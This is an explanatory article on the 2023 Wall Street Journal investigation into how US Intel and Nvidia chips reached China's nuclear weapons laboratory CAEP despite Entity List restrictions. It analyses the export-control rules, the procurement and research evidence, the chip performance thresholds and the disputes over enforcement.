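# The Wall Street Journal's 2023 investigation of US chips at China's nuclear weapons laboratory

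## CAEP and the US restrictions on it, 1997 to 2022

The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) is the state body that develops China's nuclear weapons. Since June 1997, the United States has required a government licence to supply it with American goods. In the Wall Street Journal investigation *China’s Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban*, Lin and Strumpf (2023) reported that CAEP had nevertheless bought Intel and Nvidia chips from resellers inside China at least a dozen times since 2020.

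CAEP began in October 1958 as the Ninth Institute, which the Chinese leadership set up to work on nuclear weapons. Its physicists helped to develop the country's first hydrogen bomb. Its headquarters and most of its institutes are in or near Mianyang, in the south-western province of Sichuan, and it has other sites in Chengdu, Beijing and Shanghai. The Register's *China shops around US bans to power its nuclear weapons research program* (2023) describes the Department of Energy, which maintains the US warheads, as CAEP's American counterpart. The Pentagon put China's growing stockpile at more than 400 warheads in November 2022, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 600, with more in production.

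CAEP's Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing, also founded in 1958, works almost entirely by calculation. It carries out the computations behind warhead designs. CAEP has a second computing centre near Mianyang.

### Why a weapons laboratory needs computers

China carried out its last declared nuclear test in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. Whether it has stopped testing is disputed. In *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, Rombach and Wirth discuss an allegation of secret Chinese tests, which they treat as unconfirmed. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to make such tests easier to detect. Even a state that secretly conducts small tests has far less test data than one that can freely test full-size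 devices, and it has to use simulation to fill the gap.

Warheads change in storage as explosives and plastics age, plutonium decays, and engineers replace old parts with new ones that are never quite identical. In the testing era, designers could find out whether a change mattered by exploding a device and measuring the result. Today they run a computer program, usually called a code. The code divides the warhead into a very large number of small cells and calculates, in tiny time steps, how the pressure, density, temperature and radiation in each cell respond to the neighbouring cells. Metal under the pressure of an implosion flows much like a liquid, so computational fluid dynamics, a broad field with mostly civilian uses, also includes the modelling of nuclear explosions.

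Simulations need more powerful hardware as their resolution increases. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells, and the time step usually has to be halved too, so doubling the resolution takes roughly sixteen times as much computation. Much of this computation applies the same operation to many cells at once, and graphics processors (GPUs) can be well suited to it because they do many calculations in parallel.

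More computing power doesn't make a code correct, though. The code relies on assumptions about how matter behaves at temperatures and pressures that ordinary laboratory equipment can't reach, and a wrong assumption gives a wrong answer at any resolution. Inertial confinement fusion (ICF) experiments let researchers partly check those assumptions. In a typical experiment, lasers compress a small capsule of fuel until its nuclei fuse, the same reaction that takes place on a far larger scale in a thermonuclear weapon. Researchers predict the outcome with a code, then correct the model where the measurements disagree with the prediction. Frank von Hippel, a nuclear physicist at Princeton, told Lin and Strumpf that the United States and other countries use ICF to refine the codes they use to maintain their stockpiles. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies called insight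 into nuclear weapons a primary driver of ICF work.

ICF is also a route to fusion energy, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California announced a breakthrough towards that goal in December 2022. A capsule experiment tests only some of the physics in a warhead code, since it involves no fission explosion or chemical explosive. An American chip in an ICF laboratory is therefore evidence of possible help to a weapons programme, but it is far from proof that the chip ran a warhead calculation.

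### How the Entity List works

The US Commerce Department created the Entity List in February 1997. It names foreign organisations to which suppliers may not send specified items without a licence. The Bureau of Export Administration's *The Entity List* (1997), a notice to exporters from the office now called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), traces the idea to a 1990 initiative against the spread of missiles and of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The initiative allowed the department to require a licence for normally uncontrolled goods if there was an unacceptable risk that the customer would divert them to weapons work.

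The End-User Review Committee decides which organisations go on the Entity List, following the procedure described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020). The Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation is involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. It can add an entry by majority vote, but must be unanimous to remove or change one.

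Each entry then specifies which items need a licence and how officials will treat an application for one. The range of items varies greatly between entries. In October 1997 Ben Gurion University in Israel needed licences only for computers within a certain band of performance. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Entity List* (2001) has three levels of restriction for the Chinese organisations added that year, and only the strictest applies to "all items subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. These items include EAR99 goods, which fall under the regulations but have no specific entry on the control list, and so normally need no licence for most destinations. In 2016 BIS had to amend the entries of twelve Chinese organisations because EAR99 goods had until then been exempt. CAEP's entry has had the widest scope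 from the start, so even an ordinary desktop processor that most Chinese buyers could order freely needs a licence if it is subject to the EAR and CAEP is the customer.

The condition "subject to the EAR" matters because factories outside the United States make a large share of American-designed chips. Lin and Strumpf point out that this can place a chip outside the rules. A chip's brand name therefore isn't enough to tell whether its sale to CAEP required a licence.

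Covered items remain subject to the licence requirement after they leave the United States. In 1997 the regulations on the list referred to exports and re-exports, a re-export being a shipment from one foreign country to another. By August 2011 the published description, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Persons Acting Contrary to the National Security or Foreign Policy* (2011), also included the "in-country transfer", a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. For example, an American company might lawfully ship processors to a distributor in Shenzhen, which sells them to a small computer dealer, which then wins a contract to supply a laboratory in Mianyang. If the laboratory is on the list, the dealer's sale to it is an in-country transfer that needs a US licence. For organisations listed in 2015, adding a middleman on paper does not avoid the requirement,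 because the Bureau's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) applies it to any transaction in which they act as purchaser, intermediate or ultimate consignee, or end user.

The weak point in the example is that the duty falls on the dealer, a Chinese business with perhaps no American presence and little reason to fear an American regulator. The general prohibition behind the list, which the bureau quoted in the same 2015 rule, forbids a person to "knowingly export or reexport" to a prohibited end user, so a manufacturer that sold in good faith to a distributor can answer that it didn't know. BIS has tried to narrow this defence since the beginning. Its 1997 notice told exporters that they had to look into the nature and activities of their customers, whether or not a name was on the list.

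### From case-by-case review to presumption of denial

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1997) added CAEP to the Entity List on 30 June 1997. The same rule covered Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories, the Bhabha centre in India, the Khan laboratory in Pakistan and Israel's reactor site at Dimona, among others. Exporters needed a licence to send any of them any item subject to the regulations.

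The bureau, then called BXA, listed sixteen names for CAEP and its parts in addition to CAEP's own. These were the old name "Ninth Academy", eleven Southwest Institutes (including those for fluid physics, for explosives and chemical engineering, and for nuclear physics and chemistry), a special materials factory, the Southwest Computing Center, the Beijing institute for computational mathematics and a laser laboratory in Shanghai.

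The 1997 rule required a licence for sales to CAEP, China's nuclear weapons laboratory, but did not state how officials would judge applications. By May 2001 the published entry listed the review policy as "Case-by-case basis", which meant that officials would weigh each sale with no announced leaning towards refusal. That policy stayed in force until 5 June 2020, almost 23 years after the 1997 rule, when the committee replaced it with a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it.

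CAEP's case-by-case review was mild by the standards of the Entity List. In September 2012 the committee imposed a presumption of denial on an electronics trader in the United Arab Emirates that it suspected of passing American goods to Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2012), which contained that decision, also reprinted CAEP's entry, still with case-by-case review. The rules don't record individual decisions, so they don't show how many sales to CAEP officials approved, and officials could have refused every application under this policy.

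The 2020 rule, issued before the period that the Journal examined, also added ten organisations that CAEP owned or operated or that had direct affiliations with it, on the ground that they had procured American goods for activities against US interests. Some were research centres, such as the Beijing Computational Science Research Center and the Center for High Pressure Science and Technology Advanced Research. Others had names that suggest a purchasing role: China Jiuyuan Trading Corporation, Sichuan Dingcheng Material Trade and Sichuan Zhonghe Import and Export Trade. Four of the ten shared an address, 64 Mianshan Road in Mianyang, which BIS added to CAEP's own entry on the same day.

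Lin and Strumpf wrongly report in the Journal that officials in June 2020 added the ten entities "as well as 17 aliases" that CAEP uses. The entities were new, but a comparison of the successive entries shows that the aliases were already listed.

| Date of rule | Other names in CAEP's entry | Policy on licence applications |
|---|---|---|
| June 1997 | 16 | None stated |
| May 2001 | The same 16, one of them now with the further name "902 Institute" | Case by case |
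| September 2012 | 17: the original 16 and the "901 Institute" | Case by case |
| June 2020 | The same 17 | Presumption of denial |

Sixteen of the seventeen names date from 1997, and the other, the 901 Institute, was in the entry by 2011. In 2011 the entry had nineteen names, because it also included the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China and a second Chengdu university name. BIS removed both in 2012 and gave the University of Electronic Science and Technology its own entry. In 2020 the committee changed only the licensing policy and some addresses for CAEP itself. The error most likely came from the document's layout, because BIS reprinted the whole revised entry, under the words "seventeen aliases", among the new entries.

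The slip does not change the Journal's main finding. If anything, the correct history makes it more striking, because CAEP's institutes for fluid physics and computing had been on the list by name since 1997. A supplier who checked it in 2020 or later would have found entries more than 20 years old.

### The Tianhe-2 precedent

In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security listed China's National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The university had used US-origin multicore processors, coprocessors and circuit boards to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, the latter then the fastest in the world. The committee believed that both were used for "nuclear explosive activities", but it chose case-by-case review for all four organisations.

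The official rule mentions neither Intel nor CAEP. The connection to both comes from a 2017 paper, found by Lin and Strumpf, in which researchers at CAEP's Beijing computing institute described the key role of Intel chips in Tianhe-2. The case resembles the later one in the kind of goods and the suspected purpose, but the scale was different. Tianhe-2 was a showpiece that needed tens of thousands of processors, an order a supplier could hardly overlook, while a laboratory that wants a few dozen chips can buy them from a shop.

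Washington responded by listing more organisations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added Sugon, a supercomputer maker with acknowledged military customers, and a computing institute in Wuxi that belonged to the Chinese military. In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) added four more national supercomputing centres and three companies and institutions in the chip field.

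All of these measures restrict who can buy. They can stop a sale of even the most ordinary item, but only if the seller knows who the customer is, and a customer can change its name. BIS acknowledged this in its 2015 rule, explaining that it gives no public warning before a listing because the target might speed up its purchases, set up more aliases or change addresses.

The alternative is to control which chips a company may sell. A processor's performance is the same whoever orders it, and the manufacturer can check it before shipping any. The United States had long controlled computers this way, and in October 2022 it greatly extended these controls, requiring licences to ship the most advanced computing chips to any buyer in China. Such controls block harmless customers as well as dangerous ones, so the performance threshold has to be high enough to leave ordinary commerce alone. When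 a processor below the threshold was on open sale across China, the control on CAEP still depended on a reseller asking who the buyer was.

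## What the Journal found in procurement records and research papers

Lin and Strumpf used CAEP's public procurement notices and scientific papers published by CAEP researchers. The notices list the buyer and date but usually include little about the equipment's purpose. The papers describe the work in detail and often name the computer, but researchers have no reason to mention where or when their institute bought it. A reader therefore can't trace an individual chip from its sale by a reseller to its use in a calculation.

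### The purchases

The procurement records list a dozen or more purchases from the two and a half years before the article appeared. Some of the chips came as components of computing systems, and CAEP's laboratory for computational fluid dynamics bought many of them, according to ThePrint's *China's research institute uses US computer chips despite restrictions*, a news agency's summary of the investigation.

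That laboratory is the closest link to weapons in the purchase records. Computational fluid dynamics is a largely civilian field, and TweakTown's *Chinese nuclear weapon research facilities are running Intel and NVIDIA hardware* wrongly treats the term as a code word for nuclear explosions. A fluid dynamics laboratory inside a weapons institute very probably does some weapons work, but the records don't show which of its calculations ran on the new chips.

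Buying the chips took no special skill. Chinese public bodies buy equipment by publishing a tender, taking bids and announcing the winner. A reseller with no ties to Intel or Nvidia can win if it can find stock. The chips Lin and Strumpf identified included Intel's Xeon Gold processors, which are made for servers and powerful workstations, and Nvidia's GeForce RTX graphics cards, which most buyers use for computer games. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban* notes that anyone could order both on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. The Register thought CAEP had probably used back channels and shell companies. The three CAEP affiliates with trading names that BIS listed in 2020 give that suspicion some support, but CAEP could have bought from an ordinary reseller without using either.

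Most of the chips were made with 7 to 14 nanometre processes, according to NTD's *Nuclear Lab in China Procured US Chips Despite Ban* (2023). The number once referred to the size of features on the chip, but it is now closer to a generation name. A lower number generally means that the manufacturer can fit more transistors into the same area. Chinese factories struggled to mass-produce chips at these levels, so a Chinese buyer had a practical reason to choose an American design. Data Center Dynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans* calls the chips "cutting-edge", which is an overstatement because the Journal found none that Intel or Nvidia had launched in the previous two years.

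The most detailed example is a November 2020 tender in which CAEP asked for 60 Intel processors and 49 Nvidia chips. Four of the 49 were V100s, a data-centre model that Nvidia had introduced in 2017 and had already followed with the faster A100. The V100 is much better suited to physics than a gaming card because it does high-precision arithmetic faster. Simulation codes usually store each quantity in 64 bits, known as double precision, because rounding errors can otherwise build up over many time steps. A V100 does 64-bit arithmetic at half its 32-bit speed, while Nvidia's gaming cards of that period do it at a thirty-second of their 32-bit speed or less.

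The Register points out that some gaming cards use the same processor die (the piece of silicon that does the computing) as data-centre cards. The GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, which CAEP researchers used, shares a die with the Tesla P40, and the newer RTX 4090 shares one with the L40. An export control that exempts gaming cards can therefore let through much of what it blocks in professional ones. But the P40 is itself slow at double precision, because Nvidia designed it mainly for running neural networks. So although the GTX 1080 Ti is a reasonable substitute for a data-centre card in machine learning, it is a poor substitute for V100s in double-precision simulations.

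In another notice, from September 2022, CAEP sought a supplier to maintain circuit boards designed by Cadence, an American company best known for its chip-design software. The notice suggests that CAEP already had the boards and still relied on outside help to keep them working. It is weaker evidence about chips than the 2020 tender because it doesn't concern Intel or Nvidia and doesn't show when the boards arrived.

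A tender also doesn't prove that the goods were delivered. CAEP could have cancelled the order or accepted a different model, or the winning bidder could have failed to find the goods. An award notice is better evidence because it names a seller who has agreed to supply them, but it too comes before delivery. Still, CAEP's own researchers describe computers with American chips, so at least some orders of this kind must have succeeded.

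The count is more likely to be too low than too high. CAEP has no reason to publish its secret purchases, small orders may not need a public tender, and a notice for a complete server may never mention the processor inside it. In a study cited by NTD, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology went through 66,000 published contracts of the Chinese military and found only 24 for high-end AI chips, nearly all of them American. The Chinese military very likely buys AI hardware more often than that, so the dozen purchases by CAEP are best read as a minimum.

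### Four V100s and an American weapons computer

Sierra, a supercomputer that the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory acquired for nuclear weapons simulation, used Nvidia's V100, the same model that CAEP sought in its November 2020 tender. Sierra had more than 17,000 V100s, with four in each of the roughly 4,300 separate computers, or nodes, that made up the machine. CAEP's tender sought enough V100s for one node.

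Even on the generous assumption that each of a dozen purchases brought in 49 Nvidia chips, all of them V100s, CAEP would have gained 588, or about 3 per cent of Sierra's total.

Livermore has newer machines too. *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems* (2026) describes fusion simulations run on its Tuolumne computer, which has 4,608 AMD accelerators, four in each of its 1,152 nodes. Tuolumne's peak performance is 294 petaflops, or 294,000 trillion calculations a second. Four V100s together reach about 30 trillion in double precision, roughly a ten-thousandth of that. The budgets also differ. On 30 September 2020, the computer maker HPE announced in *U.S. Department of Energy advances nuclear stockpile research and simulations* a $105 million contract for another American weapons-simulation machine, also with Intel processors. CAEP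 asked for its 60 Intel processors weeks later.

The known purchases were far too small for a leading weapons supercomputer, but they could still have been useful. Because doubling the resolution takes sixteen times as much computation, a machine with 1/4,300 of Sierra's power could do the same calculation in the same time with cells about eight times as wide, if it had enough memory. That is too coarse for many questions about a warhead, but physicists do much of their work on small problems, such as testing new code, running simplified one- or two-dimensional models, and analysing measurements.

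The comparison gives no estimate of CAEP's total computing power. Tom's Hardware writes that Chinese weapons researchers use domestic processors for high-performance computing because they can't build powerful supercomputers from leading American chips. If so, a search for Intel and Nvidia products would miss the largest machines. It would also miss computing time on other institutions' systems, such as Tianhe-2.

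### The papers

Lin and Strumpf found at least 34 CAEP papers from the previous decade whose authors reported using American semiconductors. Nuclear experts judged that the research in at least seven could help maintain a nuclear stockpile, and six of those seven concern ICF. Researchers name their hardware mainly because running times mean little without that information, but many don't name it, so the counts of 34 papers and a dozen purchases are both minimums.

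In a March 2022 paper, the researchers named two parts made for high-end desktop computers, Nvidia's GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card and Intel's Core i7-7800X processor. Nvidia launched the card in March 2017, so CAEP could have bought it at any time in the five years before the paper came out, including before the purchases that the Journal counted. The same card was common in university laboratories. *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks*, a 2021 machine-learning paper, lists it among the hardware for its experiments.

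A CAEP paper shows in more detail what such a chip can do in a laser laboratory, whether or not the Journal counted it among the 34. In *Detection of laser-induced optical defects based on image segmentation*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) set out to find damage on the glass components, or optics, of a large laser. Intense ultraviolet light leaves small defects on the optics, and these grow with further shots until staff have to replace the whole component. A camera in the target chamber photographs the optics between shots. Defects appear as bright spots, but so do reflections, stray light and faulty camera pixels, which makes the defects hard to identify.

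To train a neural network to tell real damage from stray light, the researchers used two badly damaged optics with several hundred defects between them. They photographed the optics in place, then removed and cleaned them and scanned them again without stray light, so that only real damage showed. They aligned the two sets of pictures and cut them into small squares, which gave 550 matched pairs, 440 for training and 110 for checking progress. On new pictures with 415 real defects, the network found 95.7 per cent of the defects, and 92.5 per cent of the spots it marked were real. It processed a full image in less than 30 seconds, fast enough for use between shots.

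Chu and colleagues ran all of this on "a standard workstation" with an Nvidia Tesla P100, a data-centre chip one generation older than the V100. Their contact address is 64 Mianshan Road in Mianyang, which BIS added to CAEP's entry the following year.

CAEP used this P100 to train a program that finds damaged glass, not to run weapons calculations. The program helps staff keep a laser running so that physicists can carry out experiments, some of which may yield measurements that weapons designers use to correct their codes. Each link is plausible, and a weapons programme does depend on much support work of this kind. But CAEP could have trained such a small network on many other chips, though more slowly, so the American chip probably saved time but was not essential.

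### How much the fusion papers reveal about weapons work

Von Hippel and Stewart both considered ICF research relevant to weapons because of the field's purpose, and American practice supports their view. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Does a Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough Mean for Energy Production* describes how scientists at the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's ICF laser, study the way materials turn into liquids and plasmas at high density. The results help them understand "boosted" fission weapons, in which a little fusion fuel raises the yield, and the fusion stage of thermonuclear weapons. They can also use the laser to produce X-rays and gamma rays and test whether weapon components withstand them.

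The same laser is also a tool for fusion energy research, and CAEP scientists publish on that too. In *Amplifier scheme*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to raise burn efficiency, the share of the fuel that fuses. Burn efficiency is usually below 30 per cent in the standard approach, and they consider it key to a commercially viable power station. Four of the six researchers work at the Beijing institute that does CAEP's warhead computations. In *Design of diagnosis integrated management and control system*, a presentation on AI in laser experiments, Wang Feng of CAEP's Laser Fusion Research Center also lists high-pressure physics and astrophysics among the uses of such lasers.

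CAEP does research these civilian topics, but the papers are weak evidence of how it divides its effort. Weapons scientists can publish work on power stations but generally not on warheads, so the open literature would look largely civilian even if most of the computing served weapons. For the same reason, although experts linked only seven of the 34 papers to the stockpile, CAEP's other uses of American chips weren't necessarily harmless.

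The distinction hardly matters for the Entity List, since a covered chip needs a licence even if it is only used to sort photographs of damaged glass. All 34 papers are therefore evidence that the list had not kept American chips out of CAEP, while the seven are relevant to how much the weapons programme may have gained. Quinn (2023) reports in *Despite Export Ban, Top Chinese Nuke Lab Uses US Chips* that Stewart argued the authorities should stop distributors from selling such technology when the sellers don't know who will use it. His proposal applies to the chips in both groups of papers.

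## What the companies said and how Washington reacted in 2023

Nvidia told Lin and Strumpf that the chips in CAEP's research were general-purpose graphics chips of the kind found in personal computers. Companies sell millions of PCs worldwide, and Nvidia said nobody could monitor or control where every one ends up. That is a fair answer for the GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card that CAEP could have bought from almost any computer shop, but not for the four V100s in the November 2020 tender, which are expensive data-centre products with far fewer buyers. The Journal does not quote Nvidia on the V100s.

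Intel said it complies with export regulations and sanctions, and that its distributors and customers must do the same. Cadence, whose circuit boards CAEP wanted a contractor to maintain, said it follows all US export rules, including those on listed organisations. Both statements could be true even if every purchase took place as the Journal described, because the sellers were Chinese resellers, not the manufacturers.

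CAEP did not reply to the Journal. On 30 January 2023, the day after the article appeared, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answered a question about a reported American deal with the Netherlands and Japan on chip-making equipment, not about the CAEP story. She said that American abuse of export restrictions might lead the United States to a dead end, according to Global Times' *US to lead itself to dead end by abusing export controls* (2023).

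### Who broke which rule

Intel might ship a processor from a factory in Arizona to a Chinese distributor, which sells it to a small dealer, who sells it to CAEP. Because the processor is American-made, it remains subject to the EAR throughout, and under section 744.11 the Bureau of Industry and Security forbids the dealer's sale to CAEP without a licence.

Intel's own sale is normally lawful, because the distributor isn't on the list and an ordinary processor needs no licence for China. But Intel is liable if it knows the chip will go on to CAEP. The regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and a seller who deliberately avoids finding out can also count as knowing. An order that named a laboratory in Mianyang as the final customer would therefore put Intel on notice, though a general suspicion that a few of its millions of processors reach buyers on the list probably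 would not.

The same test applies to the distributor when it sells to the dealer, but the distributor is closer to the final customer and more likely to learn who that customer is. Dealers who want a discount on a large order often have to name the project they are buying for.

A dealer that bids for a CAEP tender knows who the buyer is, because CAEP's name is on the notice. If the dealer delivers the processor without a licence, it breaks the rule. The dealer may well know nothing of American export law, but BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that it meant to break the law. A criminal conviction requires proof of "willfulness", which generally means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. If CAEP instead buys through a company with an unfamiliar name, the dealer may not know where the processor is going, and the unlawful transfer happens when that company hands the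 processor to CAEP.

CAEP can also break the regulations, which forbid buying an item with knowledge of a violation. This has little practical effect because the obvious administrative punishment is to cut the buyer off from American goods, and the United States had already restricted CAEP's access in 1997.

Small Chinese companies won most of CAEP's tenders, according to official documents that Lin and Strumpf reviewed. These companies therefore committed the clearest breaches in the supply chain, but American investigators can hardly reach them. Intel and Nvidia are within investigators' reach but probably did nothing unlawful, unless they knew more than the public evidence suggests.

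### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia has no factories of its own, so the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the V100's silicon. A V100 that travels from Taiwan to China without passing through the United States is not automatically subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), even though American engineers designed it.

The regulations can still apply to such a chip through its American content. For most goods bound for China, they apply once controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of the value. They can also apply through a foreign-direct-product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* applies to a foreign-made item that is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or that comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American tools,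 but the rules don't cover every chip because each version limits the product, the destination or the customer. The broadest of the older versions covered only products that were themselves under national security controls. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, BIS had no export controls on GPUs for China before October 2022.

For some customers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) goes further by attaching a footnote to their entries on the Entity List. In October 2022, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) attached "footnote 4" to 28 Chinese organisations. According to the bureau's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table*, a foreign-made item that derives from certain American electronics, computing or telecommunications technology becomes subject to the EAR if the seller knows that a footnote 4 organisation is a party to the deal, or that the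 item will go into a product such an organisation makes or orders.

CAEP is not among the 28. The group includes the National University of Defense Technology, the supercomputing centres connected with Tianhe-2, the camera maker Dahua and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. It also includes the "9th Academy 772 Research Institute", which belongs to a state space company and not to CAEP, although CAEP was once called the Ninth Academy. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised CAEP's entry in June 2020, it added a reference to section 744.11 but no footnote extending the entry to more foreign-made goods.

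BIS explained in the 2022 rule that the footnote was meant to close a gap, because many supercomputer parts based on American technology come from factories abroad and conventional controls would not effectively keep them from the 28 organisations. The same reasoning applies to CAEP, and it is odd that a nuclear weapons laboratory had a narrower entry than a maker of surveillance cameras. BIS may have thought that the new rules on advanced chips and supercomputers were enough, but it did not explain the choice.

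A dealer could therefore have knowingly sold CAEP a Taiwanese-made V100 without breaking the EAR, if the chip had never been in the United States and no other provision applied. The case against the sellers of Intel processors is stronger because Intel makes many of its chips in America, though it also has factories in Ireland and Israel. The Journal's evidence shows that American restrictions failed to keep the products away from CAEP. But the Journal doesn't trace individual chips to their factories, so its reporting doesn't establish how many of the dozen purchases were violations.

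### How the V100 compares with the October 2022 thresholds

The performance thresholds in the 2022 rule, which applied to any customer in China, took effect on 21 October 2022, almost two years after CAEP's tender for V100s. They would not have covered that purchase even if they had been in force at the time.

A chip needs a licence under the rule only if it can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions, and scores at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance. The score is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. If a chip can work at several lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest score.

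Nvidia (2019) lists three versions of the V100 in its data sheet. Each has its highest listed speed on the 16-bit arithmetic used to train neural networks.

| Chip | 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | Score | Data exchange (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 PCIe | 112 | 1,792 | 32 |
| V100 SXM2 | 125 | 2,000 | 300 |
| V100S PCIe | 130 | 2,080 | 32 |
| Threshold for a licence | – | 4,800 | 600 |

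The highest-scoring V100 has less than half the score set by the rule's threshold, and the V100 with the fastest connections has half the threshold data rate. Nvidia confirms on its product page that the 300 gigabytes a second is a two-way figure, which is what the rule measures. BIS uses the bit length of an operation's longest input or output, and the V100 can add up the results of its 16-bit multiplications in 32 bits, so the scores might have to be calculated with 32 bits. That would double them, but the highest would be 4,160, still below the threshold.

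The A100, Nvidia's next data-centre chip, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and exchanges 600 gigabytes of data a second. It meets both conditions for requiring a licence. In November 2022 Nvidia began marketing a replacement for China with a lower data rate. The replacement didn't need a licence because the requirement covers only chips that meet both conditions.

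This formula poorly measures a chip's value for weapons simulation. In double precision, which matters most for simulation codes, the V100 SXM2 performs 7.8 trillion operations a second, which gives a score of only 499. BIS wrote in the rule that China was using advanced computing to improve calculations for nuclear weapons, but the chip thresholds mostly cover hardware for AI. A separate provision covers parts for supercomputers, defined as systems capable of at least 100 petaflops in double precision or 200 in single precision within a limited space. CAEP sought four V100s in its tender, and reaching either figure would take more than 12,000.

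A V100 was therefore lawful to sell in China both before and after October 2022. If the chip was subject to the EAR, only the customer or the intended use could make the sale unlawful. For example, a BIS rule against supplying nuclear explosive activities applies whether or not the buyer is on the Entity List.

### The dispute over enforcement

BIS told Lin and Strumpf that American and foreign companies are responsible for the checks that keep goods away from listed organisations. It added that mass-market products pass through many hands and that "full visibility on ultimate end users is a large undertaking". The regulator's position was close to Nvidia's. BIS promised to enforce the October 2022 rules vigorously, but those rules did not cover the kinds of chips the Journal had found.

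Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer and former senior Commerce Department official, called the restrictions "insanely difficult to enforce" on transactions overseas. The market is also large. The world spent $556 billion on chips in 2021, and Chinese buyers accounted for over a third of that. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a former Defense Department official, said China's military and its suppliers can use shell companies and other tricks to evade controls on end users.

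Wolf's explanation fits the known purchases better than Allen's, because CAEP published its tenders under its own name and dealers answered them anyway. Shell companies may still have been important, since a purchase through one would probably not appear in CAEP's procurement records.

Ian Stewart proposed that distributors should not sell such technology when they don't know the end user. This would shift the burden to companies that could lose their supply, since a large distributor depends on Intel or Nvidia for its stock and a manufacturer can drop one that ignores its instructions. The proposal seems workable for V100s, which have few customers and valuable orders. It would be very costly for gaming cards, because a shop would have to identify every customer. Even then, a dealer could buy 45 cards under a false name.

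BIS could also read the tenders itself. Two journalists identified at least a dozen purchases from public records, and once BIS had the names of the winning bidders, it could warn their distributors or put the bidders on the Entity List. The House committee's majority staff suggest why this did not happen in their December 2023 report on BIS. A former official told them that the bureau had one employee proficient in Mandarin when the official worked there. The staff also complain that Beijing closed access to many public databases after American think tanks used them in reports on export controls.

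Inspections in China are a weak substitute. According to the report, two American officers carried out an average of 55 checks a year there between 2016 and 2021, when there were about 4,000 active licences. They needed Chinese consent and could request a check only within 180 days of shipment. An inspector also has to know which shipment to ask about, and BIS gets no record of the sale when a dealer sells to CAEP without a licence.

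### McCaul's review and the argument about licences

On 29 January 2023 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the Journal's article in a committee statement, *McCaul on Reports China's Top Nuclear Weapons Lab Used Restricted American Tech* (2023). "Our government doesn't have time to complain that these problems are tough," he said, probably with BIS's comment in mind. He said this was why he would thoroughly review the bureau.

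The wording suggests that the article prompted the review, but McCaul had already announced it on 20 January in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. C4ISRNET, a defence news site, reported that his complaint concerned licensing records he had been requesting since November 2020. He wanted to know how many applications BIS had refused and where the approved goods had gone. The CAEP story gave him a vivid example for an investigation he had designed for a different problem. C4ISRNET also wrote, incorrectly, that the United States had banned exports of the chips to Beijing since 1997. The restriction applied to CAEP, and other Chinese customers could buy the chips.

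McCaul mainly criticised sales that BIS had approved. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved licences worth $60 billion for sales to the telecommunications company Huawei and $40 billion for sales to the chipmaker SMIC, both on the Entity List. Between January and March 2022, it approved more than $23 billion for listed Chinese companies and refused 8 per cent of applications. These figures measure permitted sales, and actual shipments can be much smaller. According to the committee's report, licensed exports of controlled goods to China were worth $1.5 billion in 2021, although that figure does not cover all the same goods.

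At a committee hearing on 28 February 2023, Alan Estevez, the under secretary who runs BIS, said, "The Entity List is not a blanket embargo" (The Washington Times, 2023). He said that several agencies, including the State Department and the Pentagon, had reviewed the approved sales, and that the restrictions on SMIC were aimed at its most advanced production. This is a reasonable defence of the Huawei and SMIC licences, because BIS had deliberately left room for some sales to them, but it has little bearing on CAEP, whose Entity List entry covered every item subject to the EAR and carried a presumption that licences would be denied.

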